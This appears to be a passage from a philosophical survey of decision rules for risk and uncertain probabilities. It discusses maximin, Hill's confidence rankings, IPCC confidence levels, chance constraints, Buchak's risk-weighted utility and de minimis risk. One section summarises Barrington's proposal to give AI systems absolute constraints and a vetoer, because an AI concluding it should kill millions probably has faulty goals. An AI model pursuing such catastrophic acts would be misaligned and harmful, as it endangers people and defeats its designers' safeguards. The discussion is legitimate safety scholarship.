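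Maximin, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility, is not the only rule an agent can use with a set of probabilities. Under the unanimity rule, which the economist Truman Bewley developed, an agent prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability function in the set. With the set from 0.985 to 0.999, the agent has no preference between going ahead and holding back, so it needs another way to choose. The unanimity rule keeps the independence axiom and gives up completeness, whereas maximin does the reverse. A third rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. With equal weights, −5.15 and 8.99 average 1.92, and the agent goes ahead. It would hold back only if it gave the lowest figure more than about 64% of the weight.

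### Hill's rule, under which higher stakes demand more confidence

Hill's proposal, first published in 2013, replaces the single set with a series of sets, each inside the next, which he calls a confidence ranking. Confidence here means how sure an agent is of its own probability judgments, not how probable it thinks an event is. The agent has more confidence in a judgment that is true of every function in a large set than in one that is true only throughout a small set.

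Hill compares the sets to circles of scientists. The innermost circle contains the leading figures, the next all full professors, the next all active researchers, and the outermost the whole scientific community. The community holds a judgment with limited confidence if only the leading figures agree on it, and with high confidence if everyone does.

For the standard example, suppose the smallest set contains only 0.995, the next runs from 0.993 to 0.997, and the largest from 0.985 to 0.999. The agent is highly confident that the chance of safety is at least 0.98, because every value in the largest set is at least 0.98. It is less confident that the chance is at least 0.99, which is true throughout the middle set but not throughout the largest, and less confident still that the chance is exactly 0.995.

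Which set should the agent use? Hill's maxim is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence an agent needs in a belief before it relies on it. He represents this with a function D, the *cautiousness coefficient*, which assigns one of the sets to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Combined with maximin expected utility, it gives the value of an act A as

V(A) = min EUₚ(A), over all p in D(A).

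Other rules for sets of probabilities, including unanimity, can take the place of maximin in this scheme.

Hill's rule can give a different answer from a fixed set when the stakes change. Suppose the agent uses the largest set in the standard example, and so holds back. Now suppose both payoffs are divided by 100, so that going ahead gains 0.1 if the project is safe and loses 10 if it is not. The units are unchanged, so this is a smaller project for the same agent. The break-even probability is still about 0.990, and with a fixed set the agent still holds back. Under Hill's rule, the agent may decide that the smaller project calls only for the middle set, and go ahead.

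| Rule | Lowest expected utility, original payoffs | Choice | Lowest expected utility, payoffs divided by 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (0.995) | 4.95 | Go ahead | 0.0495 | Go ahead |
| Maximin, fixed set (0.985 to 0.999) | −5.15 | Hold back | −0.0515 | Hold back |
| Hill's rule (narrower set for lower stakes) | −5.15 | Hold back | 0.0293 | Go ahead |

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule could produce either pattern, because they did not say formally how the required reliability should depend on the decision.

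Hill thinks it is sensible for the stakes to matter in this way. He imagines an urn of 100 balls that contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones. For a bet that pays $1 million on black, a cautious person might pay at most $100,000, which corresponds to the lowest possible chance of black, 10%. The same person might pay much more than ten cents for a bet that pays $1 on black. Hill argues that the curvature of the utility function does not explain this difference, since the difference can remain when the stakes are measured in utility. He also shows that people who set their prices by his rule cannot be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose them money, though that leaves open how they would fare in a series of choices over time.

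The rule needs a measure of stakes, and the result can depend on where one decision ends and another begins. One measure Hill mentions is the largest amount that an act could gain or lose. Suppose someone offers the agent the original project as 100 equal shares, all of which succeed or fail together. Each share has stakes of only 10, and the agent accepts it. If it considers the shares one at a time, it can end up with the whole project, which it would have refused as a single offer. To avoid this, the agent has to recognise that the hundred offers form one decision, and it can't tell from the maxim alone when to do so.

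### The charge that maximin is too cautious

Critics have long complained that maximin expected utility makes an agent attend only to the worst case. The complaint is fair when the agent's set of probabilities is very wide. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the colour of the balls in an urn, and its set contains every chance of black from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of any bet on black is then the same as that of a certain loss, so the agent would refuse to pay even a cent for the bet, whether the prize was one dollar or a billion.

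With a narrower set, the size of the gain still matters. In the standard example, with the set from 0.985 to 0.999, the agent would go ahead if the gain from a safe project were 16 instead of 10, since the lowest expected utility would then be 15.76 − 15 = 0.76. So maximin expected utility is much less pessimistic than a rule that compares only the worst outcomes. The agent's caution depends almost entirely on the lowest probability in the set.

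Maximin doesn't always favour inaction either. Suppose a treatment has side effects that leave every patient at −10, while an untreated patient ends up at −20 with the disease and at 0 without it. A doctor who maximises expected utility should treat when the probability of disease is above 0.5, so she should not treat if her best guess is 0.45. But if her evidence allows anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the lowest expected utility of leaving the patient untreated is −12, which is worse than −10, so under maximin she should treat. In this case, the expected utility of inaction depends on the uncertain probability, while that of treatment does not. Hill suggests that the doctor might be more cautious with the second patient, but whether caution means operating or waiting depends on what happens to patients who go untreated.

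Hill answers the charge of excessive caution by letting the agent's set of probability functions vary with the stakes. An agent with a fixed set has to use the same probabilities whether it is betting a dollar or a billion. Under Hill's rule, it can use the widest set when billions are at stake, and a narrow set, or even a single probability function, when the stakes are a few dollars. It is therefore cautious only when it lacks enough confidence for the decision at hand.

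This answers the complaint about small decisions. But a safety threshold matters most in large decisions, where the agent may have to use a set as wide as any that critics objected to. In the standard example, Hill's rule and the fixed set both led the agent to give up a project that was worth 4.95 by its best estimate.

A critic can also object that maximin gives too much weight to a single pessimistic probability function. The agent in the earlier example has a credence of 0.9 in a model on which the chance of safety is 0.999, and 0.1 in one on which it is 0.959. Averaging over the two models favours going ahead. Under maximin, going ahead is worth −31.41, and would be worth the same even if the agent's credence in the pessimistic model were one in a thousand, as long as that model stayed in the set.

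In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less drastic alternative, the smooth ambiguity model. The agent gives each probability function a weight, as in ordinary averaging, but low expected utilities count for more than high ones. In a crude version, the agent doubles any negative expected utility before averaging. With the two models above, going ahead would be worth 8.09 − 6.28 = 1.81, and the agent would go ahead. If the agent tripled negative expected utilities instead, the total would be −1.33, and it would hold back. The weight of the pessimistic model matters in this model, as the critic wanted.

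Hill objects that an agent with precise weights can use them to combine its probabilities into a single credence, and asks why it shouldn't use that. Treating the weighted probabilities differently from the single credence looks like treating a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize as something other than a 10% chance. But his own view faces a similar question. When the smallest set in a confidence ranking contains a single probability function, as in the version above, the agent also has a best guess, and that guess favours going ahead. Hill would answer that the agent isn't confident enough in its best guess to rely on it at these stakes. This will convince people who share his reaction to the two patients, but to others it will look like a reason for turning down good projects.

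### Climate sensitivity

Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already give both probabilities and levels of confidence. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, a seminar presentation that draws partly on work with Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson, uses the example of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C. It also made three statements with a level of confidence attached:

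| Climate sensitivity | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2.5 and 4°C | Likely (at least 66%) | High |
| Above 1.5°C | Virtually certain (at least 99%) | High |
| Below 5°C | Very likely (at least 90%) | Medium |

In the IPCC's scheme, confidence reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. The IPCC tells its authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. This has puzzled some readers, because it is unclear how to use a probability that comes with only medium confidence.

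Hill reads the statements as a confidence ranking. The medium-confidence set contains the probability functions that satisfy all three statements. The high-confidence set is larger because its functions have to satisfy only the first two. Policymakers choose the level of confidence that suits the decision, then rely on the statements scientists make with at least that much confidence.

The confidence level required can make a large difference. At medium confidence, the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C is at most 10%. At high confidence, only the first statement applies. It allows up to a 34% chance that sensitivity is outside the range from 2.5 to 4°C, and all of that could lie above 5°C. Hill doesn't work through a particular policy, but suppose a sea wall costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if climate sensitivity is above 5°C. At medium confidence, the expected loss without the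 wall is at most 0.5, so a government following maximin should not build it. At high confidence, the expected loss could be as much as 1.7, so the government should build it. A government that requires high confidence can't rely on the 10% limit, so it has more reason to protect itself against extreme warming.

The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes, takes the opposite view of climate policy. He thinks governments should still use expected value when they lack firm probabilities, and do their best with the probabilities they can get. A government that followed his advice would need a single figure for the chance of more than 5°C. The IPCC's statements do not give one, so somebody would have to choose a number between 0 and 10%, or perhaps between 0 and 34%. The wall would not be worth building if that number were below 20%.

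Hill's division of labour resembles Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and let users decide what to do with them. Hill also wants scientists to report how confident they are in each probability, and recommends that they make statements at several levels of confidence. But Rudner's worry also applies to the choice of confidence level. The IPCC's guidance allows authors to assign different levels of confidence to findings with the same evidence and agreement. An author who hesitates between "medium" and "high" for the statement about 5°C is deciding whether some governments will build a wall, and may well have the consequences in mind.

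### What fixes the sets and the cautiousness coefficient

In the standard example, the decision depends only on whether the agent's set includes any chance of safety below about 0.990. An agent that could choose its set freely could justify either decision.

The simplest way to let the evidence determine the set, including every probability function consistent with it, is far too permissive. Hill notes that after a million draws from an urn, half of them black, the results are still logically consistent with any chance of black except 0 and 1. An agent with a set that wide would learn almost nothing from experience.

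A statistical confidence interval gives a narrower set. Suppose the agent's 0.995 comes from 1,000 trials with five failures, and the new project resembles the trials. The standard 95% interval for the chance of safety then runs from about 0.988 to 0.998. Its lower end is below the break-even probability, so under maximin the agent holds back. If the figure came from 10,000 trials with 50 failures, the interval would run from about 0.993 to 0.996, and the agent would go ahead. This is the sensitivity to the amount of evidence that Hill wanted. But the interval also depends on how cautious somebody has decided to be. With the original 1,000 trials and an 80% interval, the lower end would be about 0.991, and the agent would go ahead. When the figure comes from a single expert's judgment about a new kind of project, there may be no interval to calculate.

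Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from the agent's preferences, which determine a unique closed, convex set unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. This makes the set well defined, but gives no guidance to an agent that is still deciding what to prefer. It also makes the set hard to interpret. If one minister uses a range from 0.985 to 0.999 and another uses a range from 0.993 to 0.997, the second may have better information or may mind uncertainty less. The rule does not distinguish these cases, so a scientist who reports a set of probabilities for use in such a rule may be passing on her own taste for caution along with her beliefs.

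Hill's model separates beliefs from value judgments. The confidence ranking represents beliefs, and he would have experts supply it. They need only say which judgments they are more confident in, not by how much. The cautiousness coefficient represents a value judgment about relying on uncertain beliefs, and policymakers should set it. Hill imagines Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking and are both considering a billion-dollar bet on drawing a black ball from an urn they know nothing about. Ann takes into account every chance of black from 0 to 1, while Bob considers only those from 0.25 to 0.75. They differ only in how willing they are to base a large decision on beliefs they hold with limited confidence. Hill considers both attitudes permissible.

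On this account, two agents with the same evidence, credences and utilities could face the standard example, and one could reasonably go ahead while the other held back. Hill can explain why an agent might want more than a favourable expected utility before it acts, but he can fault an agent for going ahead too readily only if its choice conflicts with its own attitude in other decisions. His defence of the rule also sets aside how evidence should determine the confidence ranking. An agent that is confident for bad reasons can therefore follow the rule and still use a narrow set when its evidence warrants a wide one.

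## The view that the risk of disaster needs its own limit or weight

An agent can have reason for caution even when it has no doubt about the probabilities. Suppose the 0.995 in the standard example is a known chance of success, as with a pump that fails once in every 200 runs. The expected utility of 4.95 is an average of two very different outcomes, and an agent might care about the chance of the worse one as well as the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility, along with infinite values, goods that people cannot compare, and imprecise probabilities.

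An agent that cares about risk in this way can set a limit that it will not exceed for any gain, or it can give bad outcomes extra weight and still go ahead if the gain is large enough.

### Floors and limits

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the lowest probability of falling below a floor, such as the point of bankruptcy. *Comment* (2009), a note on this "safety-first" principle, contrasts Roy's investor, who tries to survive, with the one in Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio choice, who maximises expected utility.

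If returns follow a normal distribution, Roy's investor should choose the portfolio with the highest value of

(expected return − floor) / standard deviation.

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 3% and 4%. With a floor of −1%, the ratio is 0.6 for A and 1 for B. The investor chooses B, which has a 16% chance of falling below the floor, compared with 27% for A. If the floor is 2%, the ratios are 0.3 and 0.25, and she chooses A. Safety first can therefore favour the more volatile portfolio when the floor is high.

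In the standard example, with a floor of −500, going ahead has a 0.5% chance of disaster and holding back has none. Under Roy's rule, the agent would hold back even if success were worth a million. The agent would also prefer a worthless act with a 0.49% chance of disaster to a very profitable one with a 0.5% chance.

An agent with a *chance constraint* still maximises expected utility, but only among acts whose probability of disaster does not exceed a set limit. In the standard example, the agent can go ahead if its limit is 1% but must hold back if its limit is 0.1%, however large the gain.

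Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, points out that an investor with a fixed limit violates two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, continuity and independence. An agent already at its limit of 0.1% will not accept another one-in-a-billion chance of disaster for any gain, which violates continuity. Now suppose a lottery commits the agent to the project with a probability of 10% and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The lottery has a 0.05% chance of disaster and an expected utility of 0.495. An agent with the same limit would accept this lottery but refuse the project itself, which violates independence.

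A fixed limit can also lead an investor to a poor compromise. Arzac describes three portfolios with chances of ruin of 35%, 55% and 75% and expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12, respectively. An investor who limits the chance of ruin to 60% would choose the middle one. But a coin toss between the other two would have the same 55% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of about 1.0. An investor who cares only about these two quantities, and accepts the axioms of expected utility, would never choose the middle portfolio.

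Arzac uses a result of Markowitz's to show that such an investor must maximise her expected wealth minus a fixed penalty multiplied by the probability of ruin. In the standard example, an agent that did this with its expected utility would hold back if the penalty was above 990, since 0.005 × 990 = 4.95. This is still expected-utility maximisation, with a utility function that drops suddenly at the floor, so the agent needs no separate limit. If its −1,000 already includes its dread of disaster, the penalty counts that dread twice.

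According to Arzac, supporters of chance constraints admit that the limit an investor finally chooses may depend on how much expected wealth the investor would gain by relaxing it. This concession weakens the case for a strict limit. If an agent would raise its limit from 0.1% to 0.5% for a large enough gain, the limit is only a rough summary of how it trades risk against gain. If the agent wouldn't raise its limit for any gain, it needs a reason to accept a 0.1% chance of disaster for a small gain but refuse a 0.11% chance for an enormous one. One possible reason is that other people can check a fixed limit more easily than a judgment about trade-offs.

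Banks often express such limits as an amount of money. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the smallest loss that a bank has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. In the standard example, the chance of any loss is only 0.5%, so value at risk at this level is a gain of 10, and it would be the same if the possible loss were a million. At the 99.9% level, value at risk in the standard example is a loss of 1,000.

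*Expected shortfall* also accounts for how bad the worst cases are. At the 99% level, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. In the standard example, half of these cases are losses of 1,000 and half are gains of 10, so the expected shortfall is 495. If the possible loss were a million instead of 1,000, it would be about 500,000. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules on market risk because value at risk did not capture extreme losses well.

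An agent can use expected shortfall as a limit, for instance by refusing any act whose expected shortfall is above 100. Or it can subtract a fraction of the shortfall from expected utility, so a large enough gain can still outweigh the risk. In the standard example, the agent would hold back if it subtracted more than 1% of the shortfall.

### The Allais choices and Buchak's theory

The Allais choices are the best-known evidence that people give risk a weight of its own. Allais (1953) criticised the axioms of what he called the American school in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with an urn of 100 balls, in which a person chooses between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

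| Bet | Red (80 balls) | Green (19 balls) | Blue (1 ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B and C, which, as in the version with dollars, no utility function for money fits.

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* does fit them. The agent starts with the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the outcomes from worst to best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, the value of an act A is

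REU(A) = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that is not certain gets a weight smaller than its probability. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bet with an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. The agent is certain of at least −100 and has a 0.5 chance of 300 more, so the expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. With r(p) = p², the value falls to −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25.

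Suppose for simplicity that each pound in the Allais choices is worth one unit of utility. With r(p) = p², A is worth 0.2² × 1,000 = 40 and B is worth 0.19² × 1,200, or about 43, so the agent chooses B. C is worth 1,000, while D is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200, or about 987, so the agent chooses C. Taking B over A lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, and r falls by about 0.004. Taking D over C also lowers the chance of at least £1,000 by one point, from 100% to 99%, but r falls by about 0.02, which is five times as much.

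In the standard example, the value of going ahead is

−1,000 + 0.995² × 1,010 ≈ −0.075,

so the agent just holds back. The break-even probability rises from 0.990 to about 0.99504, which means that the agent accepts at most a 1-in-202 chance of harm instead of 1 in 101. But it would go ahead if success were worth slightly more than 10. The table shows the smallest gain for which an agent would go ahead under each rule, with the loss and the credence unchanged.

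| Rule | Smallest sufficient gain |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5.03 |
| Expected utility with a 1% limit on disaster | 5.03 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(p) = p² | 10.08 |
| Expected utility with a 0.1% limit on disaster | None |
| Roy's rule, floor of −500 | None |

Buchak's theory also avoids the absurd result that Matthew Rabin derived from curved utility functions. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount above $3,000.

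In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak treats the risk function as a third attitude, alongside credences and utilities. It represents how much weight a person gives to what happens in worse states compared with better ones. Two agents with the same credences and utilities can therefore choose differently in the standard example and both be rational.

The result in the standard example depends on how the utilities were measured. If the −1,000 was inferred from the agent's indifference at a credence of 0.99, it already reflects the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with r(p) = p² would be indifferent at 0.99 if the loss were only about 493, and with that loss it would go ahead at 0.995. To measure the loss separately from attitudes to risk, Buchak would compare the agent's trade-offs between outcomes in acts that rank the possible events in the same order.

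Thoma and Weisberg (*No escape from Allais*, 2019) argue that Buchak's theory applies only when the outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, and that it then does not easily explain the usual Allais choices. Someone who is sure of £1,000 is still unsure how the rest of her life will go, so even the "safe" option is a gamble.

This affects the standard example too. Suppose the agent also faces an unrelated risk, an even chance of gaining or losing 5,000. With r(p) = p², holding back is then worth −2,500 and going ahead about −2,497.6, so the agent should go ahead, whereas without the other risk it should hold back. The philosopher Rachael Briggs raises the related objection that, under Buchak's theory, one part of an act has no stable value that the agent could work out separately. Buchak replies that agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways. But an engineer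 who wanted to know whether a project was safe enough would first have to list every other risk its owner faced.

### Pettigrew's reply

Richard Pettigrew argued in a 2014 blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, and again in 2015 that an expected-utility maximiser can have all the preferences that Buchak's theory allows. He counts the act that produced an outcome as part of the outcome. Winning £50 by taking a risk is then a different outcome from receiving £50 for certain, and the agent can value the two differently.

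Pettigrew calculates an outcome's new utility by multiplying the old one by the outcome's weight in Buchak's calculation and dividing by its probability. In the standard example, with r(p) = p², the loss has a weight of 1 − 0.995² = 0.009975. Dividing this by the loss's probability of 0.005 gives 1.995, so a loss of 1,000 becomes one of 1,995. The gain has a weight of 0.995², and dividing this by its probability of 0.995 gives 0.995, so a gain of 10 becomes one of 9.95. The ordinary expected utility of going ahead is now 0.995 × 9.95 − 0.005 × 1,995, which is again about −0.075.

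Caring about how an outcome comes about does not seem irrational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat than give it to either. No utilities for "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" fit this preference, but it makes sense if she also values fairness. Similarly, Pettigrew cites Bernard Williams's view that a person may consider a death worse if he causes it himself.

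Redescribing outcomes is open to the same objection as adjusting utilities to match what doctors do, and Buchak raised a version of it. If every outcome belongs to only one act, and nothing else limits its utility, the agent's choices fit many utility functions and any probability function. Pettigrew avoids this by specifying how the new utilities depend on the old ones and on the risk function. Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

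Buchak also objects that Pettigrew's new utilities can rank the outcomes differently when the same number is added to every original utility, which should make no difference and does not change which act the agent chooses. Adding 3,000 to every utility in the standard example makes success worth 3,010 and failure 2,000. Pettigrew's method turns these into about 2,995 and 3,990, so failure ranks above success. The agent still holds back, but the new utilities clearly do not measure how much it wants each outcome. Buchak concludes that they mix up two attitudes that her theory keeps apart.

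Pettigrew shows that a preference for safety beyond ordinary expected utility need not be incoherent. The reply is less helpful for deriving a safety threshold from the sizes of the gain and the loss alone, because the figure of 1,995 depends on the risk function and on the probability of safety. The agent therefore has to settle its attitude to risk before it can work out the break-even probability.

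Redescription also makes utilities harder to measure. Von Neumann's method measures them by comparing outcomes with lotteries between other outcomes, but no risky lottery can produce an outcome such as "a gain of 10 without taking any risk". Wolfgang Schwarz still prefers to keep the simple expected-utility rule and put constraints on the utility function, though he accepts that revising the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

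### Absolute prohibitions

Some moral views forbid trading some kinds of harm against benefits. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith discusses the view that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person to spare any number of other people mild headaches. On this view, the duty not to kill has *lexical priority* over the duty not to cause headaches.

Giving a death infinite disutility is one way to model this, but it leads to absurd results. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and three drugs would cure him but have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 chance of killing him. A doctor should obviously choose the last. But if a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does leaving him untreated.

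Smith, following Chad Lee-Stronach, instead gives each outcome two numbers. The agent compares the first numbers, and considers the second only if the first are equal. A death has utility (−1, 0) and a headache has utility (0, −1). The drugs then have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor should choose the last drug.

If the bad outcome in the standard example is a death, going ahead is worth (−0.005, 9.95) and holding back is worth (0, 0), so the agent holds back. But it would also hold back if the chance of death were one in a trillion. Nobody with these values could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Smith therefore lets the agent ignore sufficiently small risks of death, and proposes defining "small" by how abnormal a death would be in the circumstances rather than how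 improbable.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes rounding the expected violation of a duty instead of ignoring small probabilities. Suppose each killing counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.02. A 0.5% chance of killing one person is then an expected violation of −0.005, which rounds to zero, so the agent may consider the benefits. The same chance of killing four people comes to −0.02, and the agent must not take it if it has an option that violates no duty. If every option carries a serious risk, rounding also lets the agent accept a tiny increase in risk for a large benefit, provided both risks round to the same figure. The rule still has a sharp cutoff, since a 0.99% chance of killing one person rounds to zero and a 1.01% chance does not.

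Barrington shows that an agent that follows this rule can violate the sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If another chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her and do no good. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives. If he knew that the first chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, and if he knew that it was not, he would have no reason to. Since he does not know, his 1% risk of killing Amber may round to zero, and the chance of preventing many deaths then favours pulling the trigger. Barrington finds this plausible for someone who believes in absolute duties, but a defender of expected utility would see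 it as a reason to reject the rule.

Barrington proposes training artificial agents with absolute constraints, because an AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. Suppose the designers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that such an act would be right and that the system would recognise this, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system has faulty goals that would lead it to attempt the act. If the system attempts the act, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that its goals are faulty. A defender of expected utility can accept this argument, because it rests on doubt about the system's goals, not on a special dislike of risk. The design with the highest expected utility may be a system that doesn't itself maximise expected utility.

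One of Barrington's designs pairs a maximiser that proposes acts with a vetoer that blocks those with too great a risk of violating a duty. In another, the designers penalise the system for taking unacceptable risks even when nothing goes wrong, such as prescribing a painkiller that works but had a 50% chance of killing the patient. Both designs depend on accurate estimates of risk. A vetoer with a limit of 1% would approve the project in the standard example if it estimated the chance of harm at 0.5%, even if the real chance was 2%. The designers also have to define the forbidden acts well enough that the system cannot find an equally harmful alternative.

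### Maximin safety

In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2018) define safety as the counterpart of regret. Regret measures how far an act falls short of the best available act in a given state, and safety measures how far it is above the worst one. The agent finds each act's smallest safety margin across all states, then chooses the act whose smallest margin is largest, without using probabilities.

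In the standard example, going ahead is the worst option if the project is unsafe, and holding back is the worst if it is safe, so both have a safety of 0. If the agent is also offered a reckless version of the project, which gains 9 if the project is safe and loses 2,000 if it is not, going ahead as planned is no longer the worst option in either state, so the agent goes ahead. If the extra option is instead to do nothing and lose 5, the agent holds back.

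People sometimes choose this way. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash, but 46% chose it when an unattractive pen was also offered. The rule makes sense for someone running from a bear, who only has to outrun the slowest person in the group. But an agent that wants to avoid losing 1,000 gains nothing from having a worse option available.

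## The view that only known facts and non-negligible risks should count

Limits on disaster and extra weights for bad outcomes make an agent pay more attention to unlikely harms. Other philosophers think an agent may instead leave some possibilities out of the calculation. On one view, it may ignore outcomes that are improbable or abnormal enough. On another, it may take a claim for granted when deciding what to do only if it knows the claim is true.

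### Fanaticism and the de minimis rule

A *de minimis* risk is one so small that an agent may legitimately ignore it. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith describes someone who is missing an ingredient for dinner and wonders whether to drive to the shops. He thinks about how long it will take and whether the shops are open, but not about the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way.

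An agent that maximises expected utility has to count every outcome with a positive probability, which leaves it open to a kind of extortion. Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people if he refuses. Even if the chance that the stranger can and will do this is only one in a billion, refusing leads to several expected deaths, so Smith would maximise expected utility by handing over the wallet. If the probability is lower, the stranger can make up for it with a worse threat.

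This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a problem Nick Bostrom described in 2009. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it lets tiny chances of vast value dominate decisions. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines fanaticism more exactly as the view that, for any certain gain, there is some prize so large that a tiny chance of winning it, and otherwise getting nothing, would be better. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson gives the example of a donor who can spend £1,500 on mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, or give it to a project to simulate brains. The project is probably physically impossible, but it would do so much good if it worked that its expected value is higher.

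Giving bad outcomes extra weight makes the mugging worse. With Buchak's r(p) = p², a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has a weight of about two in a billion. A utility function with upper and lower limits solves the problem if the limits are tight enough, because no threat can then be bad enough to outweigh its low probability. But near the limits, very different large outcomes have almost the same utility. An example in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) concerns conflicting moral theories but also applies to ordinary gambles. If utility levels off at 100, prizes of 10,000 and 100,000 both have a utility of almost exactly 100, so the agent will prefer a 51% chance of the smaller prize to a 49% chance of the larger one.

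The de minimis rule instead sets a cut-off t. The agent removes every outcome whose probability, given the act, is below t. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual:

DEU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A, and no ignored outcome occurs) × U(O).

Ignoring probabilities below one in a million lets Smith keep his wallet, but raising the cut-off to 1% means the agent in the standard example goes ahead however large the possible loss.

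| Loss if not safe | Expected utility of going ahead | Value with a 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 10 |
| 10,000 | −40.05 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | −4,990.05 | 10 |

A 1% cut-off is therefore very different from a 1% limit on the chance of disaster. An agent with the limit still includes the disaster in its calculation, and holds back when the loss is 10,000. An agent with the cut-off ignores it and goes ahead, and would not give up even 0.01 for a safeguard that removed the danger.

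A lower cut-off would keep the 0.5% in the calculation, but the agent would still ignore any danger less probable than the cut-off. Baker cites Yoaav Isaacs's objection that such an agent treats a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as if it were just a penny.

Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback when the possible outcomes are gains. Suppose an agent has a certain gain of 10, and can repeatedly give up a hundredth of its current chance of winning in exchange for a prize 1,000 times as large. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is only about one in 500 million. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must recommend gambles like this final one, allow an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity. For example, an agent with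 a 1% cut-off refuses the exchange that takes its chance of winning from just above 1% to just below, however large the prize.

Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) prefers to accept the gambles. One of his arguments is that anyone who rejects them must let the ranking of two options depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt.

### Dividing a danger into smaller ones

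An agent who ignores outcomes below a probability cut-off can exclude a danger by describing it in more detail. In an example of Smith's, a man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and one in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is just as harmful. If his cut-off is one in 15,000, he has to consider the chance of releasing asbestos. But if he lists blue and brown asbestos as separate outcomes, each has a probability of one in 20,000, and he can ignore both.

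The same could happen in the standard example if the cut-off were 0.4%. The agent would have to count a 0.5% chance of disaster, but would not have to count a 0.25% chance this year and another 0.25% chance next year.

Requiring the agent to describe outcomes in the most detail possible doesn't help. Drilling could release plaster, wood and concrete dust in millions of different mixtures, each with a probability below the cut-off. If the agent ignores all of them, it has no outcomes left to average. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with some other outcome. But when all the outcomes are about equally improbable, the agent can't ignore any of them, and the rule gives the same answer as expected-utility maximisation.

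Another variant, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end. The result then doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are described, but an agent that ignored the worst 1% would still miss the whole danger in the standard example.

### Smith's normic rule

Smith would replace the probability cut-off with the abnormality test he also uses for small risks of death. He counts a possibility as abnormal if it would need a special explanation, given the agent's evidence. For example, if a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a traffic jam. Losing at poker with three of a kind to a better hand is not abnormal in this sense, because it is unlucky but needs no special explanation.

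The agent gives each possibility X a degree of abnormality, ab(X). This is 0 for the most normal possibilities, then 1, 2 and so on, up to infinity for the impossible. The most important axiom is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

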